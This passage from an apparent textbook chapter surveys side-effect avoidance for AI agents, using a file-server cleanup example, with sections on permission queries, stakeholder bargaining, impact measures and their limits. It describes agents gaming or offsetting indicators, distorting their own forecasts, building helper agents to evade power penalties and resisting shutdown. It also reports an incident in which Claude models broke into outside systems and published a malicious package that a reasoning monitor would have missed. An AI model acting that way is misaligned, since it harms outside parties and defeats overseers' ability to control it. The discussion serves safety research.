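An agent can also ask about individual side effects instead of whole plans. The cautious planner described earlier, from Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, asks before it changes anything that people might mind. Asking about every uncertain feature would be tedious, so the planner first works out which answers could matter.

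In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The next two fastest involve moving a box and opening a door, and a slower one involves only opening the door. The robot would leave a third box and another door alone whatever its user allowed, so it needn't ask about them. To find the relevant features, the planner first plans as if every uncertain change were allowed and notes what that plan would change. It then forbids those changes in different combinations and plans again, until no new features turn up.

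If the agent may ask about only k features, it chooses the set Q with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(Q) = max over p of [V(p) − V(p_Q)]

Here p is any first-stage plan that changes at most k uncertain features, and V is a plan's value for the task. The plan p_Q is the best one the agent could safely follow after asking about Q if people allowed only the changes that p makes. The regret is the value the agent loses by asking the wrong questions.

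For the server, suppose the agent already knows a harmless but slow method, which is to remove duplicate files one by one. The other plans save time but need permission:

| Plan | Permission needed | Hours of work saved |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete old files | to delete files | 8 |
| B: compress in place | to interrupt the service | 5 |
| C: move data | to interrupt the service and to change folder locations | 7 |

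If the agent can ask about one permission, it should ask about deleting files. At worst, people refuse and it misses the five hours that B would have saved. If it asks about interruptions instead, it may miss the eight hours that A would have saved. If it can ask about two permissions, it should ask about deletions and interruptions. In the worst case, people forbid deletions but would have allowed both changes that C needs, so the agent uses B and saves two hours less than it would have with C. Any other pair of questions has a maximum regret of at least seven hours.

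Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials, in which a robot could ask a single question about k of ten carpets before setting out. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret. A simpler method that builds the question greedily did almost as well when k was small but did worse by comparison as k grew. When the question could cover nearly every carpet, even a random choice was good enough. For an agent that can ask repeatedly, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) suggests stopping once the maximum regret is acceptably low.

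Sometimes the agent knows no safe plan at the start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same three researchers have the agent ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or can show that none exists, which it then reports. Suppose the agent has two plans. Both require interrupting the service, but one also requires compressing folders and the other requires moving them. The chance of permission is 50% for the interruption, 60% for compressing and 60% for moving. Asking about the interruption first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. Starting with the folder permissions, which the agent is more likely to get, takes 2.24. Finding the best sequence of questions takes a lot of computation (about 41 seconds per question with 14 uncertain carpets), but two faster approximations came close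 to the best in simulations.

A yes or no is easier to give than a comparison of impact vectors, but it doesn't specify how much of a side effect is acceptable. If the administrator allows interruptions, the agent treats six hours and two hours as equally acceptable and takes whichever plan is better for the task. Zhang and colleagues mention more specific permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it again, but these increase the number of possible questions. Their methods also assume that permissions are independent, whereas an owner might agree to lose old files to avoid a six-hour interruption but not to avoid a short one. Targeted questions are therefore best for changes that are simply acceptable or not, and a table of plans is better when the amounts matter.

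### An agent that apologises

In *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023), the agent acts first and adjusts its priorities after a complaint. A simulated robot has to collect rubbish in a living room and return home. It should also avoid leaving a table out of place and running over a cat's tail, but no route completes the task and avoids both. As in the grid worlds from 2021, each objective has a threshold that the agent tries to meet before it pursues anything else. During training, the agent learns how to behave under eight combinations of thresholds.

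After each action, the agent checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for an unwelcome state that has just arisen, such as a disturbed cat. It then apologises with a template sentence that names the harm, and raises the priority of avoiding it. The agent learns nothing new at this point and only switches to behaviour it already knows. This process lets the user change the agent's priorities without seeing a list of plans.

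Harland and colleagues tried two room layouts, each with ten trained agents and several types of user. In one layout, complaints from a user who cared only about the cat raised the share of runs that spared the cat by 80 to 100 percentage points for seven of the eight initial threshold settings. With the eighth, the agent was already sparing it. In the other layout, with four of the settings, complaints about the table raised the share of runs in which the table ended up in its place by 70 to 90 percentage points, but lowered the share in which the agent did its job satisfactorily by 70 points.

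The method did worst when the user cared about both the table and the cat. In all 800 runs in the first layout, the agent apologised once and still disturbed the cat the next time. With one initial setting, it had avoided disturbing the cat until a complaint about the table made it change its route. An apology can't remove a conflict between two objectives, and the agent had no way to ask which mattered more.

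The simulated users complained whenever the agent caused a harm they cared about, and never for any other reason. Real users are less reliable, and some won't notice the harm in time. On the server, the agent could learn from complaints to avoid interruptions at noon. But complaints are a poor way to learn about deletions, because the files are gone before anyone complains, and the owners of the files in plan W are on leave.

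### Several people with different preferences

So far, one person has chosen the plan, but the owner of the old files prefers plan B and the colleague with a deadline prefers plan A. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a far more ambitious proposal by the researcher davidad, includes a bargaining step for such conflicts. People and AI services first build a model of the world and a formal description of what each stakeholder wants. AI systems then search for policies under various weightings of these wishes. A "bargaining solver" calculates how good each policy is for each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal compromise, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. The stakeholders receive reports on the selected policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to go ahead, for example by a weighted majority vote. In March 2024, davidad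 called the draft largely outdated and pointed to a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, describe the bargaining in more detail. A program first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative selection of them. It then finds the Nash bargaining solution by assigning these decisions the probabilities that maximise the product of the stakeholders' gains over a fallback called the disagreement point. In davidad's code for two people, the fallback is to let one of them, picked at random, decide alone.

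Suppose the owner values plans A, B and C at 0, 10 and 8, and the colleague values them at 10, 0 and 6. If the fallback is a coin toss between their favourites, each expects 5. Plan C then gives them gains of 3 and 1, with a product of 3. A lottery with a 15/16 chance of C and a 1/16 chance of A gives gains of 2.5 and 1.25, with a slightly higher product of about 3.13. The solver would therefore accept a 6% chance of deleting the owner's files, even though C is a reasonable compromise. If the fallback were worth 0 to both of them, the solver would choose C for certain. Whoever sets the fallback therefore strongly influences the result, which makes the vote afterwards an important safeguard.

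*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, by Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, compares the Nash solution with four other ways to find a compromise, including maximin, on data about loans and home visits to infants. For the loans, the stakeholders are a bank, an applicant and a regulator. Systems designed around predictions alone or a single stakeholder tended to do well on accuracy but worse on fairness and the variety of decisions. The results also depended on how self-interested the stakeholders' preferences were. The researchers wrote these preferences themselves and assumed that stakeholders report them honestly. Their framework picks the best rule by a weighted score, so someone still has to choose weights, but at a later stage.

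### Is a human chooser worth the trouble?

The main argument for having a human choose is about authority. Better forecasts can't settle whether to sacrifice one person's files or another person's evening, because that depends on what people owe each other. Wang suggests that people may want to reserve some of these decisions for humans even if AI systems become able to make them. A human chooser can also be held accountable, since the owner of the files can ask the administrator to justify the decision. But this second argument is weak if the administrator had only ten seconds to choose from an unreadable chart.

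Long lists of plans are the easiest problem to reduce. The program can use few indicators, remove plans that exceed the company's existing limits, and show only a selection of the rest. It can also group similar plans, so that the administrator first chooses between losing files and interrupting the service before looking at the details.

Framing is harder to eliminate. If the server holds 600,000 files, saying that plan A keeps 99.98% of them sounds much more attractive than saying it loses 120. Showing counts and percentages together helps. For an important decision, the program can present the plans again in a different order and with different wording. If the administrator's choice changes, they probably don't have a settled preference, and the program should record that instead of treating the latest choice as final.

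A more serious worry is that whoever generates the menu steers the choice. The shortlists above show that even a neutral-looking rule can remove plan B or C. An agent with the goal of deleting the files could do more, for example by never proposing C or exaggerating the interruption under B. To limit this, the company can fix the thinning rule in advance, have a separate program make the forecasts and keep the full list available. Letting the administrator ask for a plan that isn't on the menu also seems important, such as one that loses no files and disturbs at most three people. A second agent could search for such plans independently. These measures don't help if every system overlooks the same option, but they make deliberate steering much harder.

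It may also be unclear whose choice counts. Osika and colleagues give the example of dams on the Nile, where the release policy affects electricity in Ethiopia and water supplies in Egypt and Sudan. The three countries have no common administrator, so they have to negotiate, and a bargaining rule can at best provide a starting point. On the server, the solution is often simpler because the old files belong to one person, and the agent can ask her permission to delete them before anyone compares plans. If she says yes, the 120 lost files hardly count against plan A.

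Finally, people may have too little time to choose. A self-driving car could face many hard choices in one trip, and Wang notes that handing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. People can instead choose a rule in advance, as in liver allocation, where policymakers decide how to balance deaths against regional fairness and the rule then ranks candidates automatically whenever an organ becomes available. This loses some of the advantage of judging each case separately, but policymakers can at least see what the rule does across thousands of simulated cases before they adopt it.

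### When nobody answers

An agent that finds the disk nearly full at three in the morning may have no rule for the case and nobody to ask. It can wait, pick a plan at random, or use its own judgment to choose one.

Waiting is the best default if the delay does little harm. Inaction can still be harmful even though it scores zero on every indicator. If the disk fills up at five, the database may stop and everyone may lose the night's work. The agent can often postpone the problem with a smaller step. For example, compressing one folder that nobody has opened for a year may free enough space to last until the administrator wakes up.

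A random choice is quick and easy, and Wang grants that it may sometimes be fairer. It is suitable for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but it seems wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either leave to fight the Nazis or stay with his mother. Wang also argues that randomising partly releases the agent from accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and its choice. This is less of a problem for today's software, since the people who allowed the random choice are still accountable for the plans they included. They should exclude plans like W, which ranks last under every reasonable set of weights, and probably also plans with irreversible effects when reversible ones are available.

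The last possibility leads to what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. A person can resolve a hard choice by coming to care more about one of the values at stake, which current AI systems can't do. Sartre's student, for example, could come to see himself as a soldier or as a son, which would make the decision his own in a way that a coin toss wouldn't. Some algorithms do modify their own reward models, but within a framework that humans designed for human purposes.

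Even if the problem could be solved, there are good reasons not to try. An agent that revises its objectives may end up with ones that people don't share, and its decisions would become harder to explain. A hard choice requires only small revisions within fixed boundaries, but Wang warns that those boundaries may be difficult to draw. But there may also be urgent and serious choices for which neither a human nor a coin toss is suitable. Most philosophers doubt that it makes sense to hold AI systems themselves accountable, but if people also want to do that, the systems would have to resolve such choices and not just pick. Wang leaves open whether to try to solve the problem.

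For a job like cleaning up a disk, the argument for self-revision is very weak. The owner of the files gains nothing if the agent comes to care more about uptime before deleting them. The company would do better to decide in advance what happens when nobody replies. It could, for example, tell the agent to compress the data, message everyone affected, and leave the old files alone until somebody has looked at them.

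## Whether more indicators make harm harder to miss

Whoever chooses between the plans can take account of a harm only if the table has a column for it. Plan C, for example, has the same entries in the server table whether or not it exposes the payroll files. The obvious remedy is to add a column for confidentiality, and to keep adding columns until every serious harm shows up in at least one.

### How extra limits could help

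Suppose the company rejects any plan that loses more than 200 files, interrupts the service for more than 8 hours or disturbs more than 10 users. This rules out plan W, which deletes 40,000 files. The payroll version of plan C passes, but it fails once the company adds a limit of zero on exposed confidential files. A new limit can rule out more plans, but it never readmits one that another limit has ruled out. If the company instead rejects only dominated plans, adding indicators usually leaves it with more plans to choose from.

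With enough limits, every seriously harmful plan might break at least one of them. If so, even a very capable agent would have to do its task without serious harm, because it must satisfy all the limits at once. For example, if each indicator missed a tenth of harmful plans and the misses were independent, six indicators together would miss only one in a million.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a modern version of this idea. It replaces a single training goal with many requirements, each with its own measure of failure, set of situations and threshold. In its example, a self-driving car learns to imitate human drivers. A model that predicts routine driving slightly better can get a better average score even if it handles rare hazards much worse. If hazards have a separate threshold, good routine driving can't make up for failing to meet it.

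They then propose to test the agent on requirements it did not see in training. They measure how badly it does by its average squared violation, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate how much higher this is on the whole pool of requirements than on the training ones, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements with ten test cases each. Few companies could write that many for a file server. A cruder check needs only 59 requirements drawn at random. If the agent meets all 59, we can be 95% confident that it violates fewer than 5% of the pool.

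But both tests cover only what is in the pool, so if nobody thought to include confidentiality, no random draw will contain it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want is still an open problem.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what an agent does to the things its score omits. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. The agent's score depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps raising that score for as long as it can.

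If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows where the agent ends up under different scores.

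| Attributes in the score | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| All except well-being | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

When the score includes only two of the four attributes, true value may rise from 16 to 20, as all four attributes reach 5, and then fall to 14.1. The agent's score rises the whole time, so it doesn't show when true value starts to fall.

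More indicators clearly help in this table, but only because no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose instead that well-being has no floor, and that it starts at 100 and falls by r² when the agent raises revenue to r. At a revenue of 10, well-being is 0 and true value is 10. At a revenue of 20, well-being is −300 and true value is −280. At a revenue of 100, true value is −9,800, and the agent still has a reason to raise revenue further.

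Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that no attribute can rise or fall forever while true value stays above some fixed level, which is typical when gains bring diminishing returns. The result holds whether the score omits one attribute or fifty.

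The theorem assumes an agent that never stops optimising. An agent that only has to free 500 GB and stay within fixed limits can stop when it has done so. An agent that minimises a weighted total has more reason to continue. It might not check that the moved data is intact, because skipping the check cuts the interruption from 2 hours to 1.9 and no column records unchecked data.

### Holding things fixed and changing the score

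The same model also supports using impact penalties. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its score is a gain in true value. Under this constraint, the example's agent, scored on revenue and engagement, would do nothing, because the two are already equal and all the resources are in use.

Updating the score solves this. The designers first put revenue and diversity in the score and hold the other two attributes fixed. Revenue and diversity both move to 5, which raises true value from 16 to 18. The designers then do the same with engagement and well-being, and true value reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeatedly pairing the attribute where extra resources would add the most value with the one where they would add the least leads to the best state, if returns diminish in the usual way.

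Updating the score without holding anything fixed gives a weaker guarantee. It requires that the score contain the attributes that currently matter most, that the agent not waste resources, and that people change the score before the agent has moved far. If the agent may waste resources, the best guaranteed result is no gain, which people get by switching the agent off immediately. All these remedies are also demanding for designers, who have to keep track of attributes that the score doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

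The list of things to track may grow faster than anyone can measure them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits, and that the share the evaluation covers falls towards zero as the agent gets more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so three checks per tool could cover two thirds of them. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, and the same rate would cover 6%. The proof assumes that the combinations matter, and on a real server most pairs of tools may never interact harmfully. However, in the office tests of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unauthorised changes were more frequent when a task linked several tools, which gives the assumption some support.

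### A complete list with the wrong weights

The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only scores that leave attributes out. A score could instead include every attribute but weigh them badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any Pareto-optimal outcome, including the one people like least, some score that rewards every attribute leads a powerful enough optimiser to that outcome.

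In one example, an agent running a restaurant, whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The recommendation system can go wrong in the same way. If its score includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, revenue ends at 9.9 and the others at about 1 each. True value is then 12.8, lower than when the score ignored diversity and well-being.

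Cross and colleagues prove only that such scores exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a complete table guarantees safety. Plan W remains Pareto-optimal however many columns we add, and we will choose it if the weights are bad enough.

### Restoring the numbers

An agent can also do harm and then restore the indicators to their earlier values. It could delete the 120 old files and create 120 empty files with the same names, so that a count of missing files ends at zero. An indicator that compares the files' contents would detect this trick, but perhaps not others.

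Offsetting can be much worse when an indicator measures distance from a baseline in both directions. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment website, imagines an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Fewer deaths are a departure from the baseline, so the AI kills enough people to keep the annual death rate constant. If the indicator counts only deaths above the baseline, the AI has no incentive to kill anyone, but it could still kill as many people as it saves without changing the indicator.

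We can't forbid all offsetting, because an agent that opens a door should usually close it again. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent be allowed to undo the means of doing a task, but not the consequences of reaching the goal. On the server, it should remove the temporary copies it made during compression, but it shouldn't fill the disk up again. The rule requires a causal model of the task, and it is unclear how it would apply to tasks without a definite goal state.

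Another proposal is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh later side effects. Continuing rewards would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since they would then stop.

Exempting the consequences of the task from an impact measure creates a loophole. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People noticing their pink cars is an acceptable consequence. But if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread is also a consequence of painting the cars. Telling the two apart seems to require judging which consequences are good, and impact measures were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

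### Small impacts that add up

Limits on each job don't limit the total harm. If an agent may lose up to five files per job and runs every night, it can lose 1,825 files a year without breaking its limit. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step has the same weakness, because yesterday's losses are already part of today's baseline.

Impact is harder to measure when there are several agents. Suppose two agents have the same job, and each will do it if the other doesn't. If the first agent does nothing, the second deletes the 120 files anyway, so the first counts its own impact as zero. The second agent does the same calculation, so 120 files are lost and neither agent counts any of them. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with discovering this problem, and adds that an agent could exploit it by building its own backup agent.

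*The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests committing to a million experiments with low-impact AIs, so that any single experiment makes little difference to society. This would lower the measured impact of each experiment, but not of the million together.

For the server, the company can keep one running total for all jobs and all agents and compare it with what would have happened if none of them had run. A separate program should keep the total and enforce the limit. Arbital points out that if the agents themselves tried to minimise impact over many tasks, they would have a reason to influence which tasks people give them.

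### Good changes counted as harm

Separate indicators work well when a single measure mixes harmless changes with harmful ones. If the chemical plant described earlier had a limit on poison and no indicator for oxygen, releasing a little poison would not score better than releasing a larger amount of oxygen. Someone has to know which substances are poisonous, but that is much easier than choosing the right penalty for a kilogram of unspecified waste.

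General measures are meant to catch side effects that the list of indicators leaves out, but they also penalise unexpected benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A penalty on every departure from the baseline discourages using it. Narrow indicators have a different problem, which is that they miss unexpected harms. For most jobs, penalising a benefit is the less serious error, since the agent can report the opportunity and let someone else decide.

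### One wrong belief behind every column

The promising calculation at the start assumed that the indicators miss harm independently. If all six rely on the same forecast and that forecast is wrong, they fail together, and a tenth of harmful plans get through. Adding a seventh indicator based on the same forecast would not reduce that share.

Naiff and Goel observe that an agent has to compute both its impact and the baseline with its own imperfect model of the world. They add that the agent has an incentive to distort this model. If the model predicts that the agent's plan changes nothing, the agent avoids the penalty and can still pursue its goal in the real world. They found little research on this problem in 2023.

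Incidents have since shown how much can depend on one belief. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, but when separate copies looked at the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

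None of these models had an impact penalty, but a penalty based on their own forecasts would have been zero. A model that believes nothing around it is real will forecast no lost files, no interruption and no disturbed users, and it will forecast no harm on any indicator added to the list.

A second checker doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. So the program that forecasts the impacts should examine the systems directly rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

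Better forecasts would not have been enough in every case. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the internet was real. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An honest forecast in that case would have shown a large impact, so another program enforcing an impact limit might well have stopped the attack.

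### The case against impact measures

Sceptics doubt that any measure can withstand an agent looking for a way around it. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* proposes a demanding standard called the Omni Test. A measure passes if it would not rate any way of greatly influencing the future as low-impact, even if the AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe.

A program that cleans up disks doesn't need nearly this much, but the underlying problem also affects ordinary agents. Suppose that six indicators each miss one harmful plan in ten, and together miss one in a million. An agent that considers a thousand plans will probably never find one that all six miss. An agent that searches through a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them if it does better on the task. Every tenfold increase in the search therefore cancels the benefit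 of one indicator.

Adding indicators also produces false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects 2% of harmless plans, independently of the others, 67% of harmless plans pass with 20 indicators and only 13% with 100. In a chaotic world the problem can be worse, because almost any action eventually changes the weather. If every plan gets the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects the choice, and Arbital warns that an AI may then behave as if it had no penalty. This might happen only after the AI has learned enough to notice the distant effects, in which case early tests wouldn't reveal it.

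Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, set three requirements for using such a method in the real world:

- It should come with guarantees before the agent acts there for the first time.
- It should work when the agent can't observe everything and when small errors grow quickly.
- It should allow some actions with a high impact, because an AI might have to take drastic steps to stop a dangerous one.

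One argument against relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the reward for future tasks is that each has to learn about its environment before it can measure side effects there, so it offers little protection during the first attempts. Attainable utility preservation comes closest to offering guarantees, but they are only partial. None of the three can distinguish good drastic actions from bad ones.

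Schimpf and Fluri also describe how the reward for future tasks could stop discouraging damage. It doesn't penalise the agent for losing options that would have disappeared anyway, so if a second, hostile AI would have destroyed everything in the baseline, the first AI loses no reward by doing damage itself. They support these points with arguments, not experiments. The third requirement matters much less for an agent with a narrow job.

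### What defenders can reply

Defenders can reply that an impact measure needn't capture exactly what people value. Arbital suggests that a simple measure of all large-scale change might set an upper bound on change to the things people care about. Aliens with quite different values could probably design a measure that we would also consider safe, so the task probably doesn't depend on the details of human values.

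Naiff and Goel give further reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than value. The measure has to be accurate only for low-impact plans, because the agent shouldn't carry out the others anyway. Overestimating an impact makes the agent somewhat less useful but is otherwise safe. People also agree more about impact than about value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact but disagree about whether it is good. When people disagree about the size of an impact, a cautious agent can use the highest estimate.

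Chaos may be less of an obstacle if the indicators compare probabilities. Running a fan today may change which days have storms next year, but if the agent forecasts a 10% chance of a storm each day with or without the fan, the fan has no measured impact. Deliberately causing a storm on a particular day would raise that day's probability to nearly 100%. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach, which comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, but in 2021 they knew of no method that used it.

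One kind of indicator can also detect harm that another kind misses. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get around a penalty on its own gains in power by building a second program that gains the power instead. Indicators that describe the world, such as the twenty billion questions, apply whichever program makes the change. Adding one of these to a measure of the agent's own abilities therefore helps more than adding a second measure of its abilities.

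An impact measure can be useful even if it is too crude for choosing a plan. Arbital suggests using it to list a plan's largest effects for the operators, who then decide which are acceptable. A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's article proposed that an agent should stop and report when its task seems to require a large side effect. A reply pointed out that almost every decision has some conflicting effects, so people would have to make nearly all the decisions themselves. The commenter then suggested letting the agent go ahead when it is confident of what the human would decide. It is hard to set how confident it must be, because confidence also depends on the number of options. An agent with four equally acceptable plans might give each a 25% chance of being the human's choice, and would then stop to ask even though any of them would do.
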